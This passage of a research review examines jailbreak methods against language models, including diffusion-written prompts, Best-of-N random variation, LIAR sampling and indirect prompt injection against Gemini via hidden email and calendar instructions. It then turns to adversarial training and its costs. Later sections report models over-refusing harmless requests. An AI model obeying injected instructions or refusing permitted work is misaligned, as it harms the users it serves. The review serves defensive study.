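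Why should a model that knows nothing about the target write prompts that work on it? Lüdke and colleagues argue that all these models learned from similar text, and so largely agree on which prompts go with which responses. They turn this into a guarantee. Let α be the chance that one prompt from the diffusion model is good enough, meaning that its expected score from the judge is above some threshold. This α plays the same part as q in the earlier formula for repeated attempts. They prove that

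α ≥ Q − ε₁

Q is the share of good prompts in an ideal reference distribution, given the wanted response, and ε₁ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the diffusion model and the reference give to the same set of prompts. Similarly, ε₂ measures how far the target's responses are from the reference. The larger ε₂ is, the higher a prompt must score to count towards Q.

For example, if Q is 3% and ε₁ is 1%, then α is at least 2%, and 100 prompts include a good one at least 87% of the time. But if ε₁ is also 3%, the formula guarantees nothing. Two models can write quite similar text and still differ by much more than 3%, because small differences add up over all possible texts. The formula may therefore guarantee nothing in practice, and it's better to treat it as a description of what the attack depends on.

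The experiments give that account some support. Diffusion models further trained as question-answering assistants were poor at finding attacks, presumably because such training teaches only the forward direction. Among three diffusion models without this training, those trained on more text did better against hardened targets. However, there were only three, and the weakest began as an ordinary left-to-right model, so the amount of text may not fully explain the difference.

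A provider can limit the queries that someone sends to its own model, but it can't limit what that person does with another model on their own computer. If an attacker writes the prompts there, the provider won't see them until they are finished.

### Many attempts without training

An attacker can also skip inversion and try random variations of a request until one works. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 harmful requests, made small random changes to how each was written, and sent the changed versions to the target model until it gave a harmful response or 10,000 attempts had failed. They needed only black-box access. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when each unchanged request was sent once.

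With only 100 attempts per request, the success rate was 50% on GPT-4o, at a cost of $9, and 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old. Lüdke and colleagues measured a 13% success rate for the same kind of attack on GPT-5, which suggests that 100 attempts are now less likely to succeed. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Hughes and colleagues sent unchanged requests 500 times each to separate the effect of the changes from the effect of repetition. The changed versions succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often, depending on the model. When they removed the randomness from the target's answers, repeating an unchanged request achieved almost nothing. No particular kind of change seemed to be responsible. The attack works because each change gives the target a slightly different input, and its training to refuse happens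 to be weak on some of these inputs.

Prompts found in this way are unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, whereas the arithmetic attacks of 2023 usually kept working. A prompt that works once is enough for someone who wants a single answer, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to publish it for others.

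The success rate, written here as A, followed a regular curve as the number of attempts N grew:

−log A = aN^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model. When A is close to 1, −log A is nearly equal to the share of requests still unbroken, so this share falls roughly as a power of N. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, give a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. On that curve, every tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log A. The curve reaches 88% at 100,000 attempts and 99% at about a billion.

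If all requests were equally hard, a success rate of 41% after 100 attempts would rise to 99.5% after 1,000. The observed rate rose much more slowly, a pattern that Schaeffer and colleagues traced to requests with success rates close to zero.

Hughes and colleagues used the curve to predict the attack success rate on text requests after 10,000 attempts from the results of the first 1,000. Their predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. For spoken requests and requests inside images, they predicted the rate after 7,200 attempts, with average errors of 2.5 and 6.3 points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended up with the highest attack success rates.

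They suggest that the attack may eventually succeed on any request. The curve can't support this by itself, because aN^(−b) goes to zero as N grows for any positive a and b, so anyone who fits this formula has already assumed that the success rate will approach 100%. If the attack could never succeed on 2% of requests, the data would look almost the same until it had succeeded on most of the others.

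An attacker can succeed in fewer attempts by starting from a better prompt. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with another known attack, they reached a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 274 attempts instead of about 6,000.

Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *LIAR*, replaced the random changes with text from another language model. They used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, without training it for the task. It continued each harmful request in many different ways, and they sent all the results to the target. This succeeded on up to 99% of requests to Vicuna-7B. The method could produce prompts within 45 seconds, whereas a competing method first needed hours of training. They used some of the time saved to make more attempts, up to 1,000 per request, so speed partly explains the method's success. The prompts were also more natural than randomly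 altered ones, which makes them harder to filter out.

They describe the best possible attacker model with a formula much like the one for training. If R(x) is the reward for proposing text x, the best attacker model proposes x with probability

r*(x) = P(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how much the attacker cares about natural wording. If R(x) is log s(x), this becomes P(x)s(x)^(1/β)/Z. With β = 1 it is Bayes' rule. With β = ½ it is the distribution that results from keeping only texts that pass the test twice. As β gets smaller, the attacker model concentrates on the few texts that work best.

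Nobody can sample from r* directly, so Beetham and colleagues draw n texts from the untrained attacker model and take the one with the highest reward. They define the loss from this shortcut as the expected reward of an optimal attacker minus the expected reward of the best of n, and they derive an upper limit on it. A simplified case shows what such a limit depends on. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a share α of the attacker model's texts have a reward within ε of the maximum. The best of n texts misses this group with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so the loss is at most

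ε + (1 − α)ⁿ

If α is 1%, the second term is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Sampling can therefore come very close to the best attack without any training, as long as the attacker model occasionally writes nearly optimal texts. If it never does, α is zero and more attempts don't help. An attacker usually can't know α in advance.

Beetham and colleagues also propose a measure, called a "safety net", of how well safety training protects a model. It is the difference between the average unsafe reward of a model trained from the start to be unsafe and that of a safe model later retrained to be unsafe. They prove that this difference is no larger than the range of R_unsafe − R_safe, the gap between the rewards for unsafe and safe behaviour. But an upper limit on protection can only show that a model is weakly protected. The limit is also uninformative in the simplest case they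 consider, where the unsafe reward is the safe reward with its sign reversed. In that case the limit is twice the range of the unsafe reward, but two averages of the same reward cannot differ by more than that range.

### Why the success rates are hard to compare

Studies of the same attack on the same model have reported very different success rates. The following table includes AutoDAN, an attack that mutates human-written prompts, and circuit breakers, a form of training meant to interrupt a model when it begins to produce harmful content.

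| Attack | Target | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Llama 3 8B | 34% (Lochab and colleagues) | 70% (Lüdke and colleagues) |
| AutoDAN | Llama 3 8B | 13% (Lochab and colleagues) | 59% (Lüdke and colleagues) |
| Best-of-N | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 52% with 10,000 attempts (Hughes and colleagues) | 77% with 2,000 attempts (Lüdke and colleagues) |

In the last row, the higher rate came from a fifth as many attempts. The studies used different requests and scored the answers differently. Hughes and colleagues checked by hand every answer that their automated judge had marked as harmful. Lüdke and colleagues counted any answer that an automated judge scored above 0.5. Their ranking of attacks stayed the same with other thresholds, so comparisons within their study are more reliable than the rates themselves.

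People who check answers by hand still have to decide what counts as a success. Hughes and colleagues accepted any answer with information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete. Apart from some extra checks, their search stopped at the first answer the judge flagged. If a person later rejected that answer, the request counted as a failure. They think this is why the success rates against two models seemed to level off after many attempts. In those cases, the judge's mistakes made the models look safer by ending searches that might have succeeded later.

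The judge matters even more when the attacker model learns from it. Lochab and colleagues repeated their training with three different judges and got success rates of 83%, 89% and 94%. The 94% came from training with a classifier made for the same benchmark as the classifier that scored the final answers. This judge may have been the most accurate of the three, but the attacker model could also have learned to produce answers that both classifiers wrongly counted as harmful.

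Some requests succeed without an attack. Lochab and colleagues report that asking directly worked on 39% of requests to Orca 2, a small model from Microsoft, and on 33% of requests to GPT-3.5. Their own method reached 72% and 53%. Because success on requests that a model already accepts is very little evidence of how well an attack works, only the increases of 33 and 20 percentage points should be credited to the method.

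Small sets of requests also add uncertainty. Li and colleagues succeeded on all 50 of their harmful requests, but if the true rate over all similar requests were 94%, a sample of 50 would still give a perfect score about 5% of the time. They also warn that their automated grader produces some false positives.

These problems affect the exact size of a success rate more than the conclusion that an attack exists, because one confirmed harmful answer is enough to show that on any benchmark. A failed search is much harder to interpret. On one of the hardened versions of Llama 3 8B that Lüdke and colleagues tested, five different attacks, two of which used gradients, each succeeded on at most 2% of requests. A developer who had run only those tests could reasonably have called the model robust, but the diffusion model's prompts succeeded on 88% of the same requests.

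## Experiments on training models against the attacks found

Developers can use the working attacks they find as training data. In a round of this hardening, Freeman and colleagues first used PIRS to build a dataset of attacks, then used reinforcement learning to train the target model to answer the same sums correctly when the attacks were present.

They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers with above-average scores more likely. PPO also limits how much a single update can change the model, so that a few lucky or unlucky answers don't shift it too far.

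An answer scored 1 if the correct sum appeared anywhere in it and 0 otherwise. Models below a certain size exploited this rule by writing many numbers mixed with gibberish. The main experiments used PaLM 2-S*, a small version of PaLM 2, which learned to give only the correct answer to most problems after about 1,000 training steps.

### What one round achieved

Freeman and colleagues drew 50,000 different attacks with PIRS and made training sets of 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 30,000 from them. They trained PaLM 2-S* on each set for 2,000 steps and tested it on attacks it hadn't seen. Training set size made hardly any difference to the results, although on the smaller sets the model began to overfit earlier and its performance on other tasks fell.

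This is good news for a developer with few attacks, but also suggests a limit. All the attacks came from the same search, so a larger set mostly contained more texts of the same kinds. If the attacker model almost never proposes a certain kind of argument, drawing sixty times as many attacks adds very little training against it.

Another experiment kept the training set at 2,000 examples and varied how many argued for a wrong answer, with the rest arguing for the right one. Above a certain share of misleading arguments, adding more made little difference. Below it, the model took much longer to learn to resist attacks and did worse on new attacks written with a different template. This is probably because, when only 5% of the arguments are misleading, a model that believes every argument still scores 95%, so it can gain little reward by learning to resist them.

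The search for good training settings shows the same problem. Of fifteen runs, ten ended with perfect accuracy on a set of sums accompanied by mostly misleading step-by-step arguments, and five ended with 12.5% or less. Four of those five still got 81% to 93% of sums right when the arguments supported the right answer, so those models were evidently still following the argument.

Hardening sometimes worked very well. One test gave the model the problem 2 + 2 = Z, repeated the false line "Z=10" many times, and compared the probabilities of the answers "4" and "10". The original model gave a higher probability to "10" after very few repetitions, while the hardened model gave a higher probability to "4" until the prompt contained thousands of copies of the false line.

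### New arguments and new endings

Hardening also weakened four of the five attacks the researchers wrote by hand, even though the training set contained only PIRS attacks. The fifth, "philosophize", worked about as well after hardening as before. It uses the argument that the number 2 has no fixed meaning and could just as well stand for 3.

That attack was close to what PIRS could find, since its sophistry template gives a nearly identical argument as an example. But the hardened models in this test had trained only on attacks from one of the creative templates. Adding sophistry to the training set would probably fix this weakness, but the next unfamiliar style of argument might work just as well.

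The attacks' success also depended on how the prompt ended. Freeman and colleagues hardened one copy of the model on prompts that ended "Thus, Z=" and a second copy on prompts that ended in the form "Thus, 2+2=". They then tested both copies with both endings. On the second copy, the philosophize attack became more successful when the prompt ended "Thus, Z=". An attack that repeated the false equation worked on that copy with the ending used in its training, but stopped working with "Thus, Z=".

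The two endings ask for the same number, so a model that had learned the rule "answer the sum correctly" would treat them alike. But this rule and a narrower one, such as "ignore odd arguments that come before this ending", both earn full reward on every training example, so the reward couldn't favor either. The model seems to have learned something in between. It resisted several new attacks and became better at one-, two- and three-digit sums in wordings it had never seen, although it had trained only on one-digit sums. But its resistance depended on details unrelated to arithmetic. Freeman and colleagues found no clear pattern in the effect of the endings and concluded that hardening a model against small changes of wording probably needs a much richer set of attacks.

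### Training against attacks nobody has invented

Training a model against the attacks found lowers its average failure rate on those attacks, but full robustness means not failing on any permitted input. The training changes the model's behaviour on other inputs only through generalisation. The average failure rate on the training attacks does not show how well the training generalises, so we cannot use it to work out how varied those attacks would have to be for full robustness.

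Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, give a way to measure it on a single prompt. They compare the model π after training with the model π₀ before it. For a good answer y⁺ and a bad answer y⁻, the gap is

Δ(x) = log [π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x)] − log [π₀(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]

The gap is how much training has favoured the good answer on prompt x. Suppose that an attack on 2 + 2 gives "4" a probability of 5% and "5" a probability of 95% before hardening. If hardening changes these to 99% and 1%, the gap is about 7.5. If a different ending still gives 5% and 95% after hardening, its gap is zero, and hardening has done nothing for that prompt. When the gap is positive, the good answer may still be less likely than the bad one.

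Xie and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to prompts where this gap is close to zero or negative. Such prompts exist, they argue, for two main reasons. People sometimes label the wrong answer as better, and what a model learns about good answers may not carry over to prompts unlike those in training. Only the second reason can explain the arithmetic failures, because a program scored the sums. More accurate labels would therefore not solve the whole problem for harmful requests either.

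Some examples missing from the training data are surprisingly ordinary. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that a model may refuse a complicated optimised attack and then comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or another language. They think earlier methods concentrated on finding the worst small change to each training prompt and neglected how few prompts there were.

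Their remedy closely resembles PIRS. It uses the diffusion approach described earlier, in which a model fills in a prompt around a fixed response. For each harmful behaviour in the training set, a diffusion model wrote 1,000 prompts. Hu and colleagues tried these on the target and kept the 16 that worked best, for a total of 1,600. During training they also searched for small changes to the vectors that represent each prompt inside the model, and trained the model to refuse even with the worst of these changes. They report that the resulting models resisted a range of attacks considerably better than models hardened on fixed datasets. One of the test attacks used the same diffusion method as the training, so resisting it is weaker evidence of robustness than resisting the others.

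They also prove a limit on how much the training set can mislead. Suppose that the loss on any example lies between −M and M, and that ε is the average, over harmful responses, of the largest difference between the probabilities that the diffusion model and real language give to the same set of prompts. Then

|true average loss − average loss on the diffusion model's prompts| ≤ 2Mε

If the loss is a failure probability, M can be 1, and an ε of 3% keeps the two averages within six percentage points of each other. Nobody knows ε for a real model, and it could be far larger than 3%, as with the similar guarantee for diffusion attacks. Even a small ε would only limit an average. A prompt that people almost never write contributes almost nothing to this average, even if it always works, but an attacker can choose that prompt.

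*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) trains a defence against simulations of the internal states that a jailbroken model might have, rather than against collected attacks. In a test with the gradient attack GCG, attacks prepared without regard to the defence succeeded 7.1% of the time. The rate rose to 12.6% when the search for attacks ran against the defended model, and to 15.5% when the search also took account of how the defence worked. The defence still helped, but the first figure alone would have understated the attack's success rate by about half.

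### Attacks adapted to the hardened model

The difference can be much larger. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind hardened Gemini 2.5 against instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads for a user. For example, an email might contain a hidden command to send the user's passport number to a stranger.

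Researchers used automated searches to produce many thousands of successful attacks and placed them in varied conversations. To get good responses for training, they added a warning about private information to the prompt and kept the responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's. They then trained the model on these examples with the warning removed, and also used reinforcement learning.

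The 1,799 prompts with attacks found on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues then repeated the searches against Gemini 2.5. The following table gives the share of test cases in which each search's best attack obtained a passport number. TAP uses a language model to write and revise attacks in ordinary language, Actor-Critic also searches in ordinary language, and Beam Search looks for strings of random tokens.

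| Where the attack was hidden | Search | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar event | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar event | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar event | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell by about 47 percentage points, a real gain. But in the calendar scenario, a single attack that took 2,160 queries to find still worked in nearly every test case. Shi and colleagues say that without the new searches they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

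The results also resemble the arithmetic ones. The training set included the email function but not the calendar function, and both searches in ordinary language worked better against the calendar function. Hardening on email had also protected the calendar, but less well. Comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of hardening, because Gemini 2.5 was also generally more capable. Shi and colleagues think that its greater capability made the plain-language attacks more effective and hid part of the benefit of hardening. Google has since released stronger models, so these rates are out of date.

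A new search can also make a defence seem stronger than it is. When the same team tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, attacks adapted to the defence did worse than the old attacks in 8 of 24 comparisons. They suspect that some defences mislead the search about which changes help, so it gets stuck even though working attacks exist. The 0% for Beam Search might have a similar cause. A careful tester therefore tries both old and new attacks and judges the defence by whichever does better.

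### Repeated rounds

If new attacks appear after each round of training, developers can train the model again. Whether this eventually works depends partly on whether the attacker or the defender gains more from extra computation. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured this by giving the attacker more search steps and the defender more rounds of training. When both doubled their computation, the attack success rate rose.

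Suppose that each time the defender doubles its computation, the attacker needs only 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as much as before to keep the same success rate. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times as much computation and the attacker 256 times as much. In the study, the attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, but the range of sizes was too limited to show whether the advantage would disappear in a much larger model.

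*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adds evidence that size helps. It used Pythia models, which are small and public, to classify messages as spam or legitimate mail. The number of training examples needed to bring GCG's success rate below 10% fell roughly as N^(−0.42), where N is the size of the model. A model ten times as large therefore needed about 62% fewer examples, although each round of training took more computation.

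The choice of attack in training mattered more than model size. When training used a weaker attack that tried random tokens, no model reached the goal, regardless of its size or the number of training rounds. This agrees with the finding that more PIRS attacks from the same template added little. Repeated training helps only if the search keeps producing attacks that are strong enough and different enough from the old ones.

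Self-play is one way to keep the attacks changing. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model in two roles at once, writing attacks and answering them. The attacker role earned reward for harmful answers to harmful requests and for refusals of harmless ones, and the defender role earned reward for the opposite outcomes.

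They compared self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. The defender soon handled the fixed attacks almost perfectly, but this didn't carry over well to other attacks. On a separate benchmark of disguised harmful requests, the original Qwen2.5 14B, an open model from Alibaba, failed 74% of the time. Training on fixed attacks cut this to 51%, and self-play to 37%. Both methods also included training on the same kind of ordinary conversations.

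Training the defender alongside the attacker also made the attacks more varied. When the researchers trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks ended up using one tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Once an attacker finds a tactic that works, nothing pushes it to find others until the defender learns to resist that one.

Liu and colleagues then used three attack methods that adjust their prompts to the target. Against the 14B model, self-play training reduced the success rate of PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt, from 22% to 11%, and that of AutoDAN from 17% to 10.5%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. The self-play training used single prompts, which may be why it helped least against attacks over several turns.

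These results fall far short of the paper's theorem that the defender gives a safe response to any prompt at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour. In the proof, harmful responses earn the defender a negative reward and a plain refusal earns zero. Since the defender could always refuse, its expected reward at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt still led to a negative reward, the attacker could gain by sending it, so the two sides would not be at equilibrium.

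The argument holds only if the attacker would find any such prompt and the judge always scores correctly. A real attacker model searches only some of the possible prompts, so training can settle down because the attacker has stopped finding new attacks, even if some remain. Liu and colleagues accept that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe. They train two separate models together. They also avoid a zero-sum game, in which the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish. Their attacker is instead rewarded when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless, or the reverse.

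They report that the defender withstood strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models. However, their training keeps the attacker close to readable text and leaves strange strings of tokens to a separate filter that detects improbable text. This division is sensible, but it makes the task easier by shrinking the set of permitted inputs. The model itself may remain vulnerable to the strings the filter is supposed to remove.

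### Training a model to run backwards

All these methods need someone to search for attacks. Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, tried to build resistance into the original training instead. Besides predicting the next token, as an ordinary model does, theirs learns to reconstruct its input from the gradients that flow back from the output. Training minimises

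L = L(predicting the output) + λ L(reconstructing the input)

with λ set to 2. They hoped that a model whose output depends clearly on what it was asked would be harder to steer with a meaningless prompt. They also hoped that a developer could run such a model backwards from a bad output to see which inputs might cause it.

The experiments used a tiny model with three layers and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, trained on simple children's stories. A separate GCG attack on each version of the model searched for a nonsensical opening that would make a given continuation of a story more probable than the real opening did. The attack succeeded 95.9% of the time on the ordinary model and 82.8% of the time on the version that was best at inversion.

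However, that version was barely better at inversion than the ordinary model, recovering 22.5% of the distinct tokens in the missing text compared with 20.9%. The lower attack rate is therefore hard to attribute to a better understanding of the input, and the experiment doesn't show whether even this modest gain would hold in a large model.

Another version, which hid some input tokens and reconstructed them directly from the gradients, reduced the success rate to 0.8%. Gabrielli and colleagues repeated the whole experiment, got the same result and could not explain it. This version recovered only 2.9% of the missing tokens, so accurate reconstruction can't explain the low success rate. I suspect that the training changed the gradients in a way that misleads GCG, while other attacks would still work. The researchers used only GCG to attack their language models. Trying the openings that had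 worked on the ordinary model, or searching without gradients, would help show whether the 0.8% reflects real resistance.

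## What hardening costs in other abilities

Hardening changes the weights a model uses for everything else, so it can make the model harder to attack but worse at other tasks. Freeman and colleagues tested for this throughout their hardening runs and found that some abilities collapsed while others hardly changed.

### Side effects in the 2023 runs

One group of tests measured how well PaLM 2-S* could copy text. Each prompt showed a few examples of a text followed by its copy, then a new text to copy. The texts were random characters, random digits or equations. With four or eight examples, the model's copying usually stayed almost perfect long into training, but with only two, its accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

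Accuracy fell much further on equations than on random characters, whether or not the equations were true. If the model had only learned to correct false sums, it should still have copied true ones, so the drop probably wasn't a direct result of learning to reject "2+2=5". The model may have learned to give less weight to everything before a question, or it may have been trained for too long on one kind of answer.

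Accuracy on the attacks was still rising when copying collapsed, but it had slowed since about step 500. Freeman and colleagues therefore recommend using the copying tests to decide when to stop training, because by the time a model fails them, further training adds little resistance and does a lot of damage. When they compared hardened models on hand-written attacks, they used versions saved after 800 steps.

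Their experiments on the size of the training set ran longer, for 2,000 steps, and those on its mix ran for 4,000. Using 30,000 attacks instead of 2,000 delayed the collapse by only about 500 steps. Some of the resistance in those experiments was therefore probably measured in models that could no longer copy reliably from two examples.

The researchers also tracked several tasks from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests. Scores on most of them fell modestly or levelled off, but they fell sharply on emoji_movie, where the model must name the film that a row of emoji represents, and on strategy_qa, where the questions take several steps of reasoning. These sharp falls were in BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer. A model that has learned to reply with a single number may write shorter answers to everything, which would lower its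 scores even if it could still answer correctly.

Accuracy on word problems held up much better, staying flat for most of the training and dropping only after many thousands of steps. Each problem was a short story that mentioned numbers of objects, and the model had to add two of the numbers. The model improved on plain sums in unfamiliar wordings partly because it got better at recognising that it should answer. Early in training, it responded to some wordings by writing more problems, as if filling in a worksheet. If the prompt didn't directly ask for an answer, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 steps and then declined.

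### The missing control

Freeman and colleagues attribute the losses to too much hardening, but long training on any narrow task could have caused them, even without attacks. The reward for correct sums did not protect other abilities.

A control experiment would give a second copy of the model the same training on sums without attacks. Let A₀ be the score on some other test before training, A_c the score after training on clean sums, and A_h the score after hardening. The total loss is then

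A₀ − A_h = (A₀ − A_c) + (A_c − A_h)

The first bracket is the drop caused by narrow training, and the second is the further drop caused by learning to resist attacks. Suppose hardening lowers copying from 100% to 40%. If training on clean sums instead lowers it to 45%, resistance accounts for only 5 of the 60 points lost, but if copying stays at 98%, resistance accounts for 58. Neither the paper nor its appendices report a control trained on clean sums, so the size of the second bracket is unknown.

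Clean one-digit sums might be too easy to serve as a control. When nearly every answer is right, PPO has little to reinforce and the model barely changes. A fairer control would use sums made harder in a harmless way, such as with longer numbers, and continue training until the model had changed as much as the hardened one.

The appendix does contain a rough substitute in the word-problem results from the search for good training settings. When every sentence contained irrelevant numbers, accuracy averaged 49% for the ten models that had learned to resist the attacks and 57% for the four that had learned only to answer sums. Without irrelevant numbers, the averages were 95% and 98%. Learning to resist may therefore have reduced accuracy beyond any loss from learning sums alone. However, the runs used different settings, and the two best resistant models did better on the harder problems than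 all four sums-only models, so the extra loss was at least avoidable.

### The older frontier between helpful and harmless

Freeman and colleagues connect their losses to 2022 work at Anthropic, which they cite for the idea of a Pareto frontier, where a model can become less harmful only by becoming less helpful.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained preference models, which predict the response people would prefer. A preference model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Preference models trained on a mixture of both learned to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger models did better on both and depended less on the exact mixture.

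The same study tested whether this kind of training damages general ability. After training, small language models did worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained no examples, and about as well as before when it did. So the 2022 tension was mainly about how helpful people found the answers, even in models whose test scores had improved.

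Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had people compare responses from 52-billion-parameter models at various stages of training. Models trained on human judgements of harm showed the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Models that instead learned harmlessness from an AI's judgements, based on a short list of written principles, were less harmful at the same level of helpfulness.

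They traced part of the old trade-off to the instructions given to the people who labelled the data. Those workers had chosen the more harmless response, which probably favoured evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new comparisons, workers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. This also raised the new models' harmlessness scores, so some of their advantage comes from the new instructions. However, models trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most of their answers to provocative requests.

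### Over-refusal

Ordinary tests rarely detect over-refusal because they contain few requests that sound dangerous. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program, for example, is harmless but shares a word with requests that a model should refuse. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, to test defences for diffusion language models. Without a defence, the refusal rate was 12.22%. Self-Reminder and RPO, two defences that require no retraining, raised it to about 21% and 28%. On standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, the same defences led to refusals less than 1% of the time, so a developer who used only those tests would have thought the defences caused almost no over-refusal.

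A model may also refuse some harmless prompts nearly every time while rarely refusing others. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, with role-play or hypothetical scenarios. The model refused 17.5% of the time. For 91% of the prompts, at least one of four responses was not a refusal, compared with the 99.9% expected if every response had the same independent 17.5% chance of being a refusal. The model refused the other 9% of prompts all four times, so asking again would probably help little with these, and they account for about half of its refusals. The study used the responses that weren't refusals as training examples, to teach the model that harmless requests can look like jailbreaks.

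Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, measured how training Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist jailbreaks affected over-refusal. They collected harmful requests that the model refused when asked directly but answered when they were part of a jailbreak, then trained it to treat both versions alike. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) taught the model to give the jailbreak the same response it had given the direct request. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead made the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, more similar for the two prompts.

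The following table gives averages over two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On one jailbreak set, BCT reduced the success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused substantially more harmless requests. ACT reduced the success rate less, but did not significantly increase refusals. The harmless sets contained only 191 requests in total, so the difference in refusals between the two methods is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of harmless requests answered were 67% to 84% for BCT and 82% to 94% for ACT.

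Some of the extra refusals caused by BCT were avoidable. Irpan and colleagues chose training settings by a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and other settings gave smaller safety gains with fewer extra refusals. They also left out the harmless examples that developers normally add to training to prevent over-refusal, so that they could compare the methods in isolation. But they didn't run a new search for attacks against the trained models. The experience with Gemini 2.5 and hidden instructions suggests that such a search could find many more working attacks, so BCT may protect less than the table indicates.

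### Lost reasoning ability

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and safety training can disrupt this. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. Every response in the DirectRefusal dataset was a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while the responses in another dataset, SafeChain, contained long reasoning. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a difficult science test, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

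| Model | Safety training | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek 32B | None | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek 32B | DirectRefusal | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek 32B | SafeChain | 54.6% | 42.1% |
| LIMO 32B | None | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| LIMO 32B | DirectRefusal | 34.9% | 1.2% |
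| LIMO 32B | SafeChain | 41.4% | 30.5% |

The average accuracy of s1.1-32B on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with DirectRefusal and to 56.3% with SafeChain. The underlying model scored 40.8% before it was trained to reason, so DirectRefusal more than cancelled the benefit of that training.

Huang and colleagues conclude that there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off when safety training comes after reasoning training. The results for LIMO don't fit this well, because SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by eight points without making it any safer. The DirectRefusal results may have another explanation. Five passes through 1,000 examples of the same short reasoning could teach a model to stop thinking early, which would hurt it on hard problems whatever the examples were about. A control with harmless questions and equally short reasoning would test this, but the main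 experiments don't include one. The harmful questions also came without any attack, so the study measures the loss of ability from safety training in general, which may differ from the loss from hardening.

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as how much reasoning performance drops after safety training, or zero if it doesn't drop. This is a useful measure of the total damage, but like the figures from 2023, it can't separate the effect of learning to be safe from the effects of the format, length or quality of the training examples.

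Some evidence suggests that the loss comes from the training examples. SafeChain's responses came from a larger DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek 32B lost only one point on GPQA after training on them, though it also became only slightly safer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the idea more directly by rewriting safety examples to resemble what the target model would write itself. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for DirectRefusal and 21.2% for another dataset, R1-ACT, while keeping the safety gains. Reasoning also suffered more when the examples were less like the model's own writing. The study shows that much of the loss was avoidable, but rewriting may change several features of the examples, so it doesn't show which one reduces accuracy.

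### Refusing true corrections

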